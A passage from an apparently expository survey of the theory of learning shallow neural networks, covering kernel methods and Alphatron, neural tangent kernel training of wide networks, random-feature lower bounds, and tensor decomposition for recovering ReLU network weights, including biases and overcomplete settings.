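(u(a) − u(b))(a − b) ≥ (u(a) − u(b))²

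for all a and b. Taking λ = 1 and expanding the square then gives

‖v_{t+1} − v‖² ≤ ‖v_t − v‖² − E_t.

Every round with error above ε brings v_t closer to v by a fixed amount. The squared distance starts at no more than B, so within about B/ε rounds some predictor has error at most ε. The squared error may have many bad local minima as a function of the weights, but they do not affect the proof, which relies on the distance to v instead.

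When the weight vectors of the hidden sigmoids and the output weight vector all have norm 1, the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d, k and 1/ε under any distribution on the unit ball. Goel and Klivans also gave an algorithm that learns an AND of t halfspaces with margin ρ in time polynomial in d and (t/ε)^{O(1/ρ)}. This is polynomial for constant ρ, unlike the previous best bound. It is not polynomial for the cryptographic ANDs, because their margins shrink as the dimension grows.

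Because Alphatron relies on the kernel, the ReLU's kink limits it too. When the hidden units are ReLUs, its theorem requires 2^{O(k/ε)} examples, so it does not guarantee a running time polynomial in k or 1/ε, even for a plain sum of ReLUs.

### Eigenvalue decay

All these bounds hold for the worst distribution on the ball. In another 2017 paper, the same two researchers asked what happens when the data are simpler than in this worst case. The matrix with entries K(x_i, x_j)/m has eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, and the r-th eigenvalue measures how far the examples' feature vectors spread in their r-th most important direction.

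For a vector v with ‖v‖² ≤ B, all the directions after the r-th together contribute at most λ_{r+1}B to the mean square of the predictions. Once λ_{r+1} is below ε/B, the learner can ignore them, and the problem has effectively r unknowns. If the eigenvalues satisfy λ_i ≤ C i^(−p), this happens at about

r = (CB/ε)^{1/p}.

The norm bound now enters as B^{1/p} instead of B. With p = 2, for instance, the exponent in 2^{O(1/ε)} is halved. The weights still need a norm bound, since otherwise B would be infinite, but B can be large if the decay is fast.

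For k hidden ReLUs feeding into a ReLU output, B is 2^{O(k/ε)}, and decay with p of order k/ε makes the running time polynomial in all the parameters. This was the first assumption on the data alone, apart from the norm bounds, to give a polynomial running time for ReLU networks. The two researchers pointed out that eigenvalues decay in common data sets, but the required decay is extremely fast. If p is exactly k/ε, then for k = 10 and ε = 0.1 the tenth eigenvalue must be below C · 10^(−100), so the data must lie almost entirely in a few directions of the feature space. Inputs that spread evenly in all d directions have about d equal eigenvalues of order 1/d, so C would have to be about d^{p−1}. Gaussian inputs spread this way, and the algorithms that exploit them use Hermite polynomials to extract information about the weights.

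## Wide networks trained by gradient descent, 2017–2020

Kernel regression replaces the network with a fixed set of features, but practitioners train an actual network. They start from random weights and repeatedly move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, either on all the examples (gradient descent) or on a few at a time (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). Between 2017 and 2020, several groups proved that this procedure finds a good predictor if the network being trained (not the target) is wide enough. The proofs show that training a very wide network, suitably scaled, is close to kernel regression.

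### Why a wide network is almost linear in its weights

Write r for the width of the learner's network, to keep it apart from the target's width k. Take one hidden layer without biases,

f(x) = (1/√r) · Σ_s a_s ReLU(w_s·x),

and inputs of length 1. The learner draws each w_s from a standard Gaussian, sets each a_s to +1 or −1 at random, and trains only the w_s. The random signs make most of the sum cancel, so the factor 1/√r gives an initial output of order 1.

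Suppose training has to change the output at x by C. The derivative of f with respect to w_s is a_s x/√r if unit s is active and zero otherwise. If every weight vector moves a distance δ in the most useful direction, the output changes by about √r·δ/2, because about half the units are active. A movement of δ = 2C/√r is enough, so each weight vector has to move less in a wider network.

As long as no unit switches on or off, f is exactly linear in the w_s. A movement of length δ can switch a unit only if w_s·x starts within δ of zero. Since w_s·x is a standard normal variable, at most a fraction 0.8δ of the units, or about 1.6C√r, start that close. Treating a switched unit as unswitched changes f by at most δ/√r = 2C/r, so the total error of the linear approximation is at most about 3.2C²/√r. With C = 1 and r = 10,000, each weight vector moves by 0.02, up to 160 units switch, and the error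 is at most 0.032. A full proof must bound this error on all the examples throughout training, which requires a much wider network.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes the effect to scaling and shows that width is not essential. Almost any parametric model behaves this way when multiplied by a large number α, if its initial output is near zero. Moving the parameters by order 1/α then changes the output by order 1, while the curvature contributes only α·(1/α)² = 1/α. The factor 1/√r in a wide network has the same effect, because it lets many tiny parameter movements add up to a large change in the output.

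### Training as kernel regression

The features of the linearized network are its derivatives at initialization. For two inputs x and x', the inner product of their feature vectors is x·x' times the fraction of units that are active on both. As r grows, this fraction approaches the probability that a random direction has a positive inner product with both inputs, so the kernel becomes

K(x, x') = (x·x')(π − θ)/(2π),

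where θ is the angle between x and x'. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this kind of kernel its name. They proved that in a fully connected network of any depth with a smooth activation, the kernel stops depending on the random weights as the width goes to infinity, and stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found that the linear model also closely predicted the training of networks of practical size.

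For squared error, the training process has an explicit solution. Let H be the matrix of kernel values K(x_i, x_j) for the m examples, y the vector of labels, u_t the network's predictions after t steps, and η the step size. Then

u_{t+1} = u_t − ηH(u_t − y),

and if the predictions start near zero, the remaining error after t steps is (I − ηH)^t y. The part of y that lies along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor 1 − ηλ at each step. The training error therefore goes to zero whenever the smallest eigenvalue, λ_0, is positive, which is the case if no two inputs are parallel.

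*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) used this formula to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. On pairs of classes from two standard image datasets, the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread evenly over all the eigenvectors.

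Networks can fit random labels, so zero training error does not guarantee good predictions. Simon Du and co-authors proved in 2018 that a width of order m⁶/λ_0⁴ is enough to fit any labels, where m is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, m⁶ alone is 10^18.

### Which targets a wide network learns

A learning guarantee needs an assumption on the target, which in this setting is usually a bound on its norm in the kernel's feature space. Daniely (2017) proved an early result of this type in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, using the initial outputs of the last hidden layer as features. For one hidden layer these are the values ReLU(w_s·x), and their kernel is, up to a constant, the Gaussian average (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π with inputs and weights exchanged, so the average is over weights and θ is the angle between two inputs. SGD trains all the weights,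 but the output weights start at zero and the hidden weights move so slowly that training succeeds as if the hidden weights were fixed.

For any input distribution and any labels, the trained network does nearly as well as the best function of squared norm at most B. With one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs of length 1, the required width is about B³/ε⁴ plus d, up to logarithmic factors. Polynomials of constant degree with polynomially bounded coefficients satisfy the norm bound with polynomial B. The theorem also covers networks of depth up to about log d.

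Daniely noted that his theorem uses little of the network's capacity. With n hidden units, the functions it covers take about n^(1/3) examples to learn, while the class of all functions the network can compute takes about n². He did not aim for the larger class because known hardness results probably rule out learning it.

Arora and colleagues identified targets that training the hidden weights can learn. For a bounded loss with slope at most 1, the main term of their bound on the test error is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/m). If the target is a sum of terms α_j(β_j·x)^{p_j}, where each power p_j is 1 or an even number, then

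√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3 Σ_j p_j |α_j| ‖β_j‖^{p_j},

however many examples there are. For a linear target with a unit weight vector the right-hand side is 3, so 1,800 examples bring the main term down to 0.1 in any dimension. For the fourth power it is 12, and the number rises to 28,800. The width must be polynomial in m, 1/λ_0 and 1/δ.

The odd powers are missing because of the architecture. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, a one-hidden-layer network without biases can compute only the sum of a linear function and an even function, so it cannot represent (β·x)³ at any width. Adding a constant coordinate to the input removes the restriction.

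In *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) assumed a target network with one hidden layer, unit weight vectors, bounded output weights and a smooth activation φ(z) = Σ_i c_i z^i, such as a sine or a sigmoid. SGD on a wider ReLU network does nearly as well as the best such target, for any distribution and any labels. The number of examples needed is polynomial in the target's width and 1/ε, and grows only logarithmically with the trained network's width r.

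The learner's width must be polynomial in 1/ε and in a measure of the activation's complexity. This measure is at least Σ_i C^i |c_i|, where C is a large constant and the c_i are the activation's Taylor coefficients. For the sine, this sum does not depend on ε, so the bound counts as polynomial, but the sum is about 10^4342 when C = 10⁴, the paper's example value.

The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues gives no useful bound when the target itself consists of ReLUs, and they left a better bound as an open problem. A smooth function that approximates a ReLU to within ε has complexity 2^{O(1/ε)}. The ReLU's kink causes this exponential dependence on 1/ε, as it does in kernel regression.

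### Polylogarithmic width under a margin condition

All these widths are polynomial in the number of examples or in 1/ε. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) removed both polynomial dependences for classification, where the labels y are ±1 and only the sign of the output matters.

They assume that an infinitely wide linearized network can classify the data with room to spare. Precisely, there must be a function v that assigns to every possible weight vector z a vector v(z) of length at most 1, such that

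y · E_z[(v(z)·x) 1{z·x > 0}] ≥ γ

for almost every example (x, y). Here z is Gaussian, 1{z·x > 0} is 1 when a unit with weights z is active on x and 0 otherwise, and γ > 0 is the margin.

With r random units in place of the expectation, the left-hand side falls below γ by at most √(2 ln(m/δ)/r) on all m examples at once. A width of 8 ln(m/δ)/γ² therefore preserves half the margin. Training uses the logistic loss, which falls exponentially as an example moves to the correct side of the boundary, so reaching a loss of ε takes a total movement that grows only with log(1/ε). The full proof requires a width of order

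(ln(m/δ) + ln(1/ε)²)/γ⁸,

and SGD then needs about 1/(γ²ε) examples.

The required width depends steeply on the margin γ. For a million examples, γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01, their explicit formula for reaching a small training loss gives about 10^15 hidden units. Doubling the number of examples increases this width by 2%, but halving the margin multiplies it by 256.

The size of γ depends on the data. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ_0, the condition holds with γ = γ_0/2. For random labels, the corresponding kernel margin is at most about 1/√(20m), so a width polynomial in 1/γ is again polynomial in m.

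The noisy 2-XOR problem lies in between. The first two coordinates of the input are (±1, 0) when the label is +1 and (0, ±1) when it is −1, the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs, and the whole vector is scaled to length 1. For this problem γ is at least 1/(60d), so about d² examples are enough for constant accuracy. Colin Wei and co-authors had proved that any classifier based on the tangent kernel needs that many.

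Yet a network of four ReLUs can compute |x_1| − |x_2|, which has the right sign on every input. A learner that tried this formula on every pair of coordinates would need only about log d examples. The kernel needs so many more because its features treat all directions alike and do not adapt to the two coordinates that matter.

### One ReLU and exponentially many features

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that this inability to adapt can be exponentially costly, even when the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a single ReLU. The learner draws r features f_1, …, f_r from any distribution that does not depend on the target, and predicts with u_1f_1(x) + … + u_rf_r(x). The features may be the units of a random network of any depth, the derivatives in a linearized network, or kernel functions K(x_i, x)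 centred on training inputs, as long as their norms are not exponentially large. There is then a target ReLU(w*·x + b*), with w* of length d³ and b* of order at most d⁴, for which a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

r · max_i |u_i| ≥ e^{cd}/(200d⁴)

for a constant c > 0, except with small probability over the choice of features. Either the number of features or the size of their coefficients must be exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that large coefficients do not help and the number of features alone must be exponential.

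The proof uses a triangular wave ψ, which zigzags between −1 and 1. Over the range that matters, ψ equals a sum of about 6d² ReLUs with slopes that alternate in sign. If w is a vector of length d in a random direction, the function ψ(w·x) oscillates rapidly along w and is constant in every perpendicular direction.

Waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated. For Gaussian x,

E[sin(u·x) sin(v·x)] = ½(e^{−‖u−v‖²/2} − e^{−‖u+v‖²/2}),

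and if u and v are perpendicular vectors of length d, both exponentials equal e^{−d²} and cancel. They stay tiny for any two directions that are well apart, and a space of d dimensions contains exponentially many such directions. No fixed function of moderate norm can correlate noticeably with more than a few of these waves, so its squared correlation with ψ(w·x), averaged over w, is exponentially small.

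The correlation between a combination of r features and ψ(w·x) is therefore at most about r · max_i |u_i| · e^{−cd}. But ψ(w·x) has a mean square of at least 1/6, so a good approximation must correlate substantially with it. If the features could accurately approximate each of the 6d² ReLUs that make up ψ, adding up those approximations would give a good approximation of ψ. The features therefore cannot accurately approximate all of these ReLUs.

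The theorem concerns high accuracy, because dividing the target by d³ gives a unit weight vector and turns the error of 1/50 into 1/(50d⁶). A low-degree polynomial can still roughly approximate a unit-norm ReLU, but the theorem rules out a method of this kind that needs resources only polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Other methods can learn this target. With exact labels, linear programming finds a single ReLU under any distribution, and Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that gradient descent on a single unit learns one under Gaussian inputs, at least without a bias.

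### Width does not remove the hardness

A network of polynomial width trained for polynomially many steps is an efficient improper learner, so the cryptographic lower bounds apply to it. If the lattice problem of Klivans and Sherstov is hard, SGD cannot learn to decrypt from ciphertexts at any polynomial width. Therefore, although extra width makes the optimization easy, the margin γ on such data must be smaller than every inverse polynomial in d, and the squared norm B in Daniely's theorem must be larger than every polynomial in d.

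The single ReLU differs because it is easy to learn and only the fixed features fail. The remedy is to let the hidden weights move far enough to adapt to the target, which theorists call feature learning. Zhao (2026) similarly writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that theorems about nearly linear training may explain why very wide networks converge, but not how they learn features. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also cite a gap in practice, with accuracies on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark of 96% for a standard deep network and 77% for an infinitely wide tangent kernel.

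### Training that moves the hidden weights

The second theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues was an early step beyond linearization. The learner trains both hidden layers of a ReLU network, and the target may multiply the outputs of two smaller networks with smooth activations. So many units switch on or off during training that the linear approximation becomes useless, and the proof replaces it with a quadratic one that keeps the interaction between the layers. For any small constant c > 0, the learner reaches an error of at most (1 + c) times that of the best target, plus ε. The algorithm is SGD modified to add noise, explicitly penalize the weights and gradually shrink the network. In 2019 Allen-Zhu and Li proved, as Ji and Telgarsky report, that a network with shortcut connections between its layers can reach a much lower test error on some targets than any kernel method with the same number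 of examples.

Changing the scaling is another way to leave the linear regime. If the output is an average of the units, with a factor 1/r in place of 1/√r, moving every weight vector by δ changes the output only by order δ. The weights must then move substantially, however wide the network is. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with this scaling and random noise added to every step.

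The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on k hidden directions. When the noise is weak enough, the weight vectors cluster around those directions, so training recovers the target's parameters as well as predicting its output. The squared prediction error is then about kd/m for m examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is essentially the best possible rate. The result assumes that the learner knows the form of the target's nonlinearity. It describes the distribution of weights that training eventually converges to, so the rate bounds the number of examples but not the running time.

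## Well-conditioned weights and tensor decomposition, 2015–2021

A narrow network depends on its input only through the k directions of its hidden weight vectors, whereas fixed features treat all directions alike. When the inputs are Gaussian, the average of the label times a suitable polynomial of the input is a simple function of these vectors, so a learner can estimate the average from examples and solve for the vectors. Between 2015 and 2021, several groups used this idea to design algorithms that recover the weights in polynomial time.

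This approach requires the hidden weight vectors w_i to be linearly independent and not too close to dependent. The condition number κ measures how close they are. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix W whose columns are the w_i. Orthonormal vectors have κ = 1, and κ grows without limit as the vectors approach linear dependence.

### Averages that reveal the weights

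Hermite polynomials are a family of polynomials suited to the Gaussian distribution. The first few are

He_0(t) = 1, He_1(t) = t, He_2(t) = t² − 1, He_3(t) = t³ − 3t, He_4(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3.

If s and t are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, then E[He_m(s) He_n(t)] equals m! ρ^m when m = n and zero otherwise. Dividing He_m by √(m!) gives a polynomial h_m with mean square 1.

The ReLU is an infinite combination of the h_m, with coefficients c_m = E[ReLU(z) h_m(z)] for a standard normal z. For unit vectors w and v, the variables w·x and v·x have correlation w·v, so only one term of the combination survives in the average

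E[ReLU(w·x) h_m(v·x)] = c_m (w·v)^m.

In a network without biases, one can give every w_i length 1 by moving its length into a_i. Adding up the units gives

E[f(x) h_m(v·x)] = c_m Σ_i a_i (w_i·v)^m.

The learner does not know the right-hand side, but it can estimate the left-hand side for any direction v. A tensor, which is an array with m indices where a matrix has two, stores the answers for all v at once. Write w^⊗m for the tensor whose entry at position (j_1, …, j_m) is the product w_{j_1}⋯w_{j_m}. The Hermite moment tensor of degree m is then

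T_m = c_m Σ_i a_i w_i^⊗m.

For m = 2, it is the average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I)/√2, and it equals the matrix c_2 Σ_i a_i w_i w_iᵀ.

The coefficients come from integration by parts, which gives E[g(z) He_m(z)] = E[g'(z) He_{m−1}(z)]. Applying this twice replaces the ReLU with its second derivative, a unit spike at 0. For m ≥ 2, therefore,

c_m = He_{m−2}(0) / √(2π m!).

Hermite polynomials of odd degree vanish at 0, so c_m = 0 for every odd m above 1. For even m, |c_m| falls slowly, in proportion to m^(−5/4), because of the ReLU's kink. The first nonzero values are c_0 ≈ 0.40, c_1 = 0.5, c_2 ≈ 0.28 and c_4 ≈ −0.08.

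The matrix T_2 is not enough to identify the weights. If w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular unit vectors with equal output weights, w_1w_1ᵀ + w_2w_2ᵀ is the same matrix for every perpendicular pair of unit vectors in their plane. The degree-4 term distinguishes these pairs. For a direction in the plane at angle φ to w_1, the sum of fourth powers is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which is 1 along either weight vector and 1/2 halfway between them. Since c_3 = 0 for ReLUs without biases, degree 4 is the lowest degree that works. Its signal is weak, accounting for only 1.3% of the mean square of a unit's output.

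### Jennrich's algorithm

Decomposing a tensor into a sum of terms such as a_i w_i^⊗4 is NP-hard in general. But when the w_i are linearly independent, Jennrich's algorithm, which Harshman published in 1970, does it with ordinary linear algebra.

Pick two random symmetric matrices G and H. Multiply T_4 by G along its last two indices and add up, which leaves the matrix

A = c_4 Σ_i a_i (w_iᵀGw_i) w_i w_iᵀ = W D_G Wᵀ,

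where D_G is a diagonal matrix. Do the same with H to get B = W D_H Wᵀ. Now multiply A by the inverse of B, taken within the span of the w_i. The factors Wᵀ cancel, leaving

A B⁺ = W (D_G D_H⁻¹) W⁺.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the w_i, and the eigenvalue of w_i is (w_iᵀGw_i)/(w_iᵀHw_i). Because G and H are random, the eigenvalues are almost surely all different, so the eigenvectors are unique up to length and sign. Solving the linear equations T_2 = c_2 Σ_i a_i w_i w_iᵀ then gives the output weights a_i, and T_1 = ½ Σ_i a_i w_i determines the signs of the w_i.

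With exact averages, this works however close the w_i are to dependence. With estimates, κ matters in two places. If σ is the smallest singular value of W, then B can have an eigenvalue of order σ², and inverting B can magnify errors by a factor of order 1/σ². In addition, a small change to a matrix can turn its eigenvectors a long way if they are nearly dependent. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, use a precise version that Bhaskara and co-authors proved in 2014. To recover every term to within ε, it is enough that each entry of the tensor has error at most

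poly(ε) / poly(κ, d, 1/δ),

where δ measures how far the w_i ⊗ w_i are from being parallel in pairs. Estimating T_m with total error η takes about d^m k²B⁴/η² examples, up to logarithmic factors, if B bounds the sizes of all weights and biases. The whole procedure therefore runs in polynomial time as long as κ is at most polynomial in d.

### Smooth activations and local descent

*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) gave the first guarantee of this kind for general smooth activations. The inputs need not be Gaussian, but the learner must know their probability density p(x), as an experimenter does when choosing the inputs, for instance in a drug trial or a poll. The method replaces Hermite polynomials with score functions, which are the derivatives of p, each divided by p. If p is Gaussian, these are the Hermite polynomials up to sign.

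The algorithm decomposes the third-degree tensor to find the hidden weight vectors, uses a Fourier method to find the biases, and fits the output weights by linear regression. For Gaussian inputs the main term in the number of examples is about

(k d³/ε²) · s_max²/s_min⁶,

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of W. For unit weight vectors, the last factor is 1 in the orthonormal case and can be as large as κ⁶ otherwise. Even at κ = 1, taking d = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1 gives about a billion examples. The theorem covers sigmoid-like activations whose third derivative has a nonzero average. The ReLU without a bias fails this condition, since c_3 = 0.

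Two years later, in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) reduced the dependence on the dimension from d³ to d. They first used the degree-2 matrix to estimate the k-dimensional subspace that the w_i span, then projected the higher-degree tensor onto this subspace and decomposed the resulting k × k × k array. When the third-degree tensor vanishes, as it does for ReLUs, they used the fourth-degree tensor and multiplied it by a random vector to remove an index.

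Tensor decomposition can also be used only to find a starting point for gradient descent. Close to the true weights, the squared error curves upwards in every direction, so each step of gradient descent shrinks the distance to them by a constant factor. The number of examples needed to recover the weights to within error ε then grows as log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for tensor decomposition alone.

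The curvature depends on κ and on a second measure of conditioning, λ, which is the product of all k singular values of W divided by the k-th power of the smallest. Zhong and colleagues' bounds are polynomial in λ, which can make them exponential in the width k even when κ is small. For example, if one singular value is 1 and the others are all 2, then κ is only 2, but λ is 2^(k−1), or about 500,000 for k = 20.

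The proof of convergence also requires a smooth activation. It covers the squared ReLU, max(0, t)², but not the ReLU itself, although the tensor step works for both. In experiments with five squared-ReLU units and κ = 2, the number of examples needed for recovery grew roughly in proportion to d. Gradient descent converged quickly from the tensor estimate but failed to converge when both layers started from random weights. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) extended tensor initialization followed by gradient descent to ReLUs with noisy labels. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches the level set by the noise and the number of examples.

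### Changing the loss or the width

Tensor decomposition also explains why gradient descent struggles without such a start. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, used the Hermite expansion to rewrite the squared error. If the learner's network has output weights a'_i and unit hidden weight vectors v_i, its mean squared error is

Σ_m c_m² ‖Σ_i a_i w_i^⊗m − Σ_i a'_i v_i^⊗m‖²,

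so gradient descent on the squared error is trying to decompose infinitely many tensors at once. In a test with 50 orthonormal ReLUs in 50 dimensions, equal output weights and no noise, none of five runs of SGD found the target, although each step used fresh examples. When Ge, Lee and Ma kept only the terms of degree 2 and 4 in the learner's activation, SGD did find it, but they could not prove that it always would.

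They did prove this for a different loss. For orthonormal w_i and as many learned vectors v_j, it is, up to constant factors,

Σ_i a_i [Σ_{j≠l} (w_i·v_j)²(w_i·v_l)² − μ Σ_j (w_i·v_j)⁴] + μ' Σ_j (‖v_j‖² − 1)².

The first term is zero if no target vector overlaps with two learned vectors. The second is lower when each v_j lines up with a single w_i, and the third keeps the lengths near 1. The learner can estimate this loss without knowing the w_i, because the terms that contain them are averages of the label times polynomials of degree 4 in x. Every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, where the v_j match the w_i up to order, sign and a slight change of length. SGD therefore recovers the weights in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

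The proof requires every a_i to be positive, since a negative a_i would turn the penalty on overlaps into a reward. It also treats the ratio of the largest to the smallest output weight as a constant. For weight vectors that are independent but not orthogonal, a change of variables reduces the problem to the orthonormal case. With equal output weights, this multiplies the error bound by κ. The redesigned loss is noisy because it relies entirely on the weak fourth-degree signal. The experiments used batches of 262,144 examples, compared with 256 for the ordinary squared error.

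Another remedy is to keep the squared error and widen the learner's network. Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, proved that gradient descent on a wide, randomly initialized ReLU network can learn certain targets with orthonormal hidden weight vectors. With polynomially many examples and steps, it reaches an error that shrinks faster than 1/d. No kernel method with polynomially many features is as accurate on these targets, so nearly linear training of the hidden weights cannot explain the result. However, the theorem covers only κ = 1 and does not guarantee arbitrarily small error for a fixed d.

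### Networks with several outputs

Recovery is easier if the network has at least as many outputs as hidden units. The label is then a vector y = A ReLU(Wᵀx), where column A_i of the matrix A holds the output weights of hidden unit i. For any vector u, u·y is the output of a network in which unit i has output weight u·A_i. If the columns of A are linearly independent, some u is perpendicular to all of them except one, so u·y is the output of a network with a single ReLU.

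Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, built an algorithm on this fact. It doesn't need Gaussian inputs, only a distribution in which x and −x are equally likely. For a single ReLU with output z = ReLU(w·x), averaging over x and −x removes the nonlinearity and gives

E[zx] = ½ E[xxᵀ] w,

so w = 2 E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[zx]. The same trick gives E[z²] = ½ wᵀE[xxᵀ]w. Substituting for w produces an equation that contains only measurable averages, and every u that isolates a single unit must satisfy it. Other vectors u can satisfy it too, so the full algorithm uses moments up to degree 4 to find the right ones.

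This approach requires A and W to have full rank. It also assigns a matrix to each pair of units and requires these matrices to be linearly independent. The matrix for units i and j is the average of (w_i·x)(w_j·x) xxᵀ over the inputs on which w_i·x and w_j·x have opposite signs. If two units switch on and off together on every input, for example, their matrix is zero and the condition fails. If the inputs are not symmetric, a practitioner can add the negative of every input to the data, but must then label twice as many examples.

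Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, showed how to recover the weights exactly when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are noiseless. Their algorithm finds approximate weights, then solves a system of linear equations, which is possible because a ReLU network is linear once one knows which units are active. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the dimensions and in the condition numbers of A and W, and do not depend on ε. With random noise in the labels, the algorithm recovers the weights approximately, and the bound depends on 1/ε.

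This result depends heavily on the network having many outputs. Bakshi and colleagues also prove a theorem for fewer outputs, with running time κ^{O(k)} times a polynomial, but it requires that no column of A be a non-negative multiple of another. With one output, each column is a single number, so this condition allows at most one unit with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight.

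### Biases

None of these results for ReLUs allowed biases, so they left out targets as simple as a cubic. Awasthi and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021 for networks with a single output and Gaussian inputs.

The second derivative of ReLU(z + b) is a spike at z = −b, not at 0. The same integration by parts therefore gives, for m ≥ 2,

√(m!) T_m = Σ_i (−1)^m He_{m−2}(b_i) φ(b_i) a_i w_i^⊗m,

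where φ(b) = e^(−b²/2)/√(2π) is the Gaussian density. At degree 4 the factor He_2(b) is b² − 1. A unit with a bias of exactly 1 or −1 therefore contributes nothing to T_4, and no decomposition of T_4 can find its weight vector. The table gives the coefficient of a_i w_i^⊗m for several biases.

| Bias | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 |
| 1 | 0.242 | −0.242 | 0 |
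| −1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | −0.108 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | −0.0000074 | 0.000036 |

Decomposing T_3 as well solves this problem. A unit's coefficient in T_3 is proportional to its bias b, so it is zero only for units with zero bias, which can be recovered from T_4. The larger of |b| and |b² − 1| is always at least 0.618, so at least one of the two tensors gives a usable signal for every unit of moderate bias. The same holds at higher degrees, because consecutive Hermite polynomials have no roots in common.

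After running Jennrich's algorithm on both tensors, the learner merges the two lists of vectors and removes duplicates, counting vectors that differ only in sign as the same. It then solves linear equations for the coefficients in T_2 and T_3. Multiplying the coefficients in T_m by √(m!) gives ζ_2 = a φ(b) and ζ_3 = −a b φ(b) for each unit, so b = −ζ_3/ζ_2 and a = ζ_2/φ(b).

For example, a unit with a = 2 and b = 1 has coefficients ζ_2 = 0.484 and ζ_3 = −0.484, which give b = 1 and a = 0.484/0.242 = 2. If Jennrich's algorithm returned −w instead of w, ζ_3 would have the opposite sign and the learner would get b = −1. The learner can correct this with the first-degree moment, Σ_i a_i Φ(b_i) w_i, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b and is always positive. Here the unit contributes 1.68w, which is −1.68 times the learner's vector. The negative coefficient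 shows that the learner's vector and b both need their signs reversed.

The method fails for units with very large biases because φ(b) shrinks so fast. A unit with b = 5 is active on all but about 3 in 10 million inputs, so it is practically a linear function. A unit with b = −5 is practically zero. If several units have large positive biases, only the sum of their linear functions can be recovered from the data. Awasthi and colleagues recover only the units whose biases are at most of order √(log(1/ε)) and approximate all the others by one linear function. A final regression on the recovered units and the input coordinates gives a network with mean squared error at most ε² and at most k + 2 hidden units. Two extra units are enough because any linear function is a difference of two ReLUs.

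If all the biases are moderate, the algorithm also recovers every parameter. In both cases the running time is polynomial in d, k, 1/ε, the bound on the weights, and the inverse of the smallest singular value of W.

### More units than dimensions

Linearly independent weight vectors cannot outnumber the input dimensions, so every guarantee described so far requires k ≤ d. Higher tensor powers can remove this limit. In the plane, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 are dependent, but the matrices w_i w_iᵀ that they form are not:

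(1 0; 0 0), (0 0; 0 1), ½(1 1; 1 1).

In d dimensions, up to d(d + 1)/2 of the matrices w_i w_i^⊤ can be linearly independent, and for the tensors w_i^⊗ℓ the maximum is of order d^ℓ. Jennrich's algorithm can use these tensors in place of the vectors w_i. For ℓ = 2, it treats T_5 as a d² × d² × d array and T_6 as a d² × d² × d² array. When d = 100, this allows almost 5,000 hidden units. But estimating T_6 takes on the order of d⁶ examples, or 10^12, even before counting the other factors.

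The theorem now needs the tensors w_i^⊗ℓ to be well-conditioned, a condition that is hard to check for an unknown network. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice, shows that the condition usually holds. An adversary picks any network, and then nature adds independent Gaussian noise of variance τ²/d to every entry of W, which moves each weight vector by about τ. With high probability, the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the w_i^⊗ℓ is then at least

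(c_ℓ/√k) (τ/d)^ℓ,

where c_ℓ > 0 depends only on ℓ, as long as k is at most 99% of the largest possible number of independent tensors. For constant ℓ, Awasthi and colleagues therefore learn the perturbed network in time polynomial in d, k, 1/ε, 1/τ and the bound on the weights.

So almost every small perturbation of a network that defeats the algorithm is learnable. This does not show that a particular network with duplicated units or some other exact structure is learnable. The guarantee may not extend to deeper networks either, since Daniely and colleagues later gave evidence that smoothed networks with two hidden layers and an activation on the output are hard to learn.

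When k exceeds d, the learner can still predict the output but may be unable to recover the signs of the weight vectors. For example,

ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

does not change if both x_1 and x_2 change sign, because the difference between the two versions is x_1 + x_2 − (x_1 + x_2) = 0. For prediction the ambiguity is harmless. The final regression includes both ReLU(w·x + b) and ReLU(−w·x − b) for each recovered unit, and these differ only by a linear function.

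### Two nearly parallel units

Parameter recovery can be difficult even when prediction is easy. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x),

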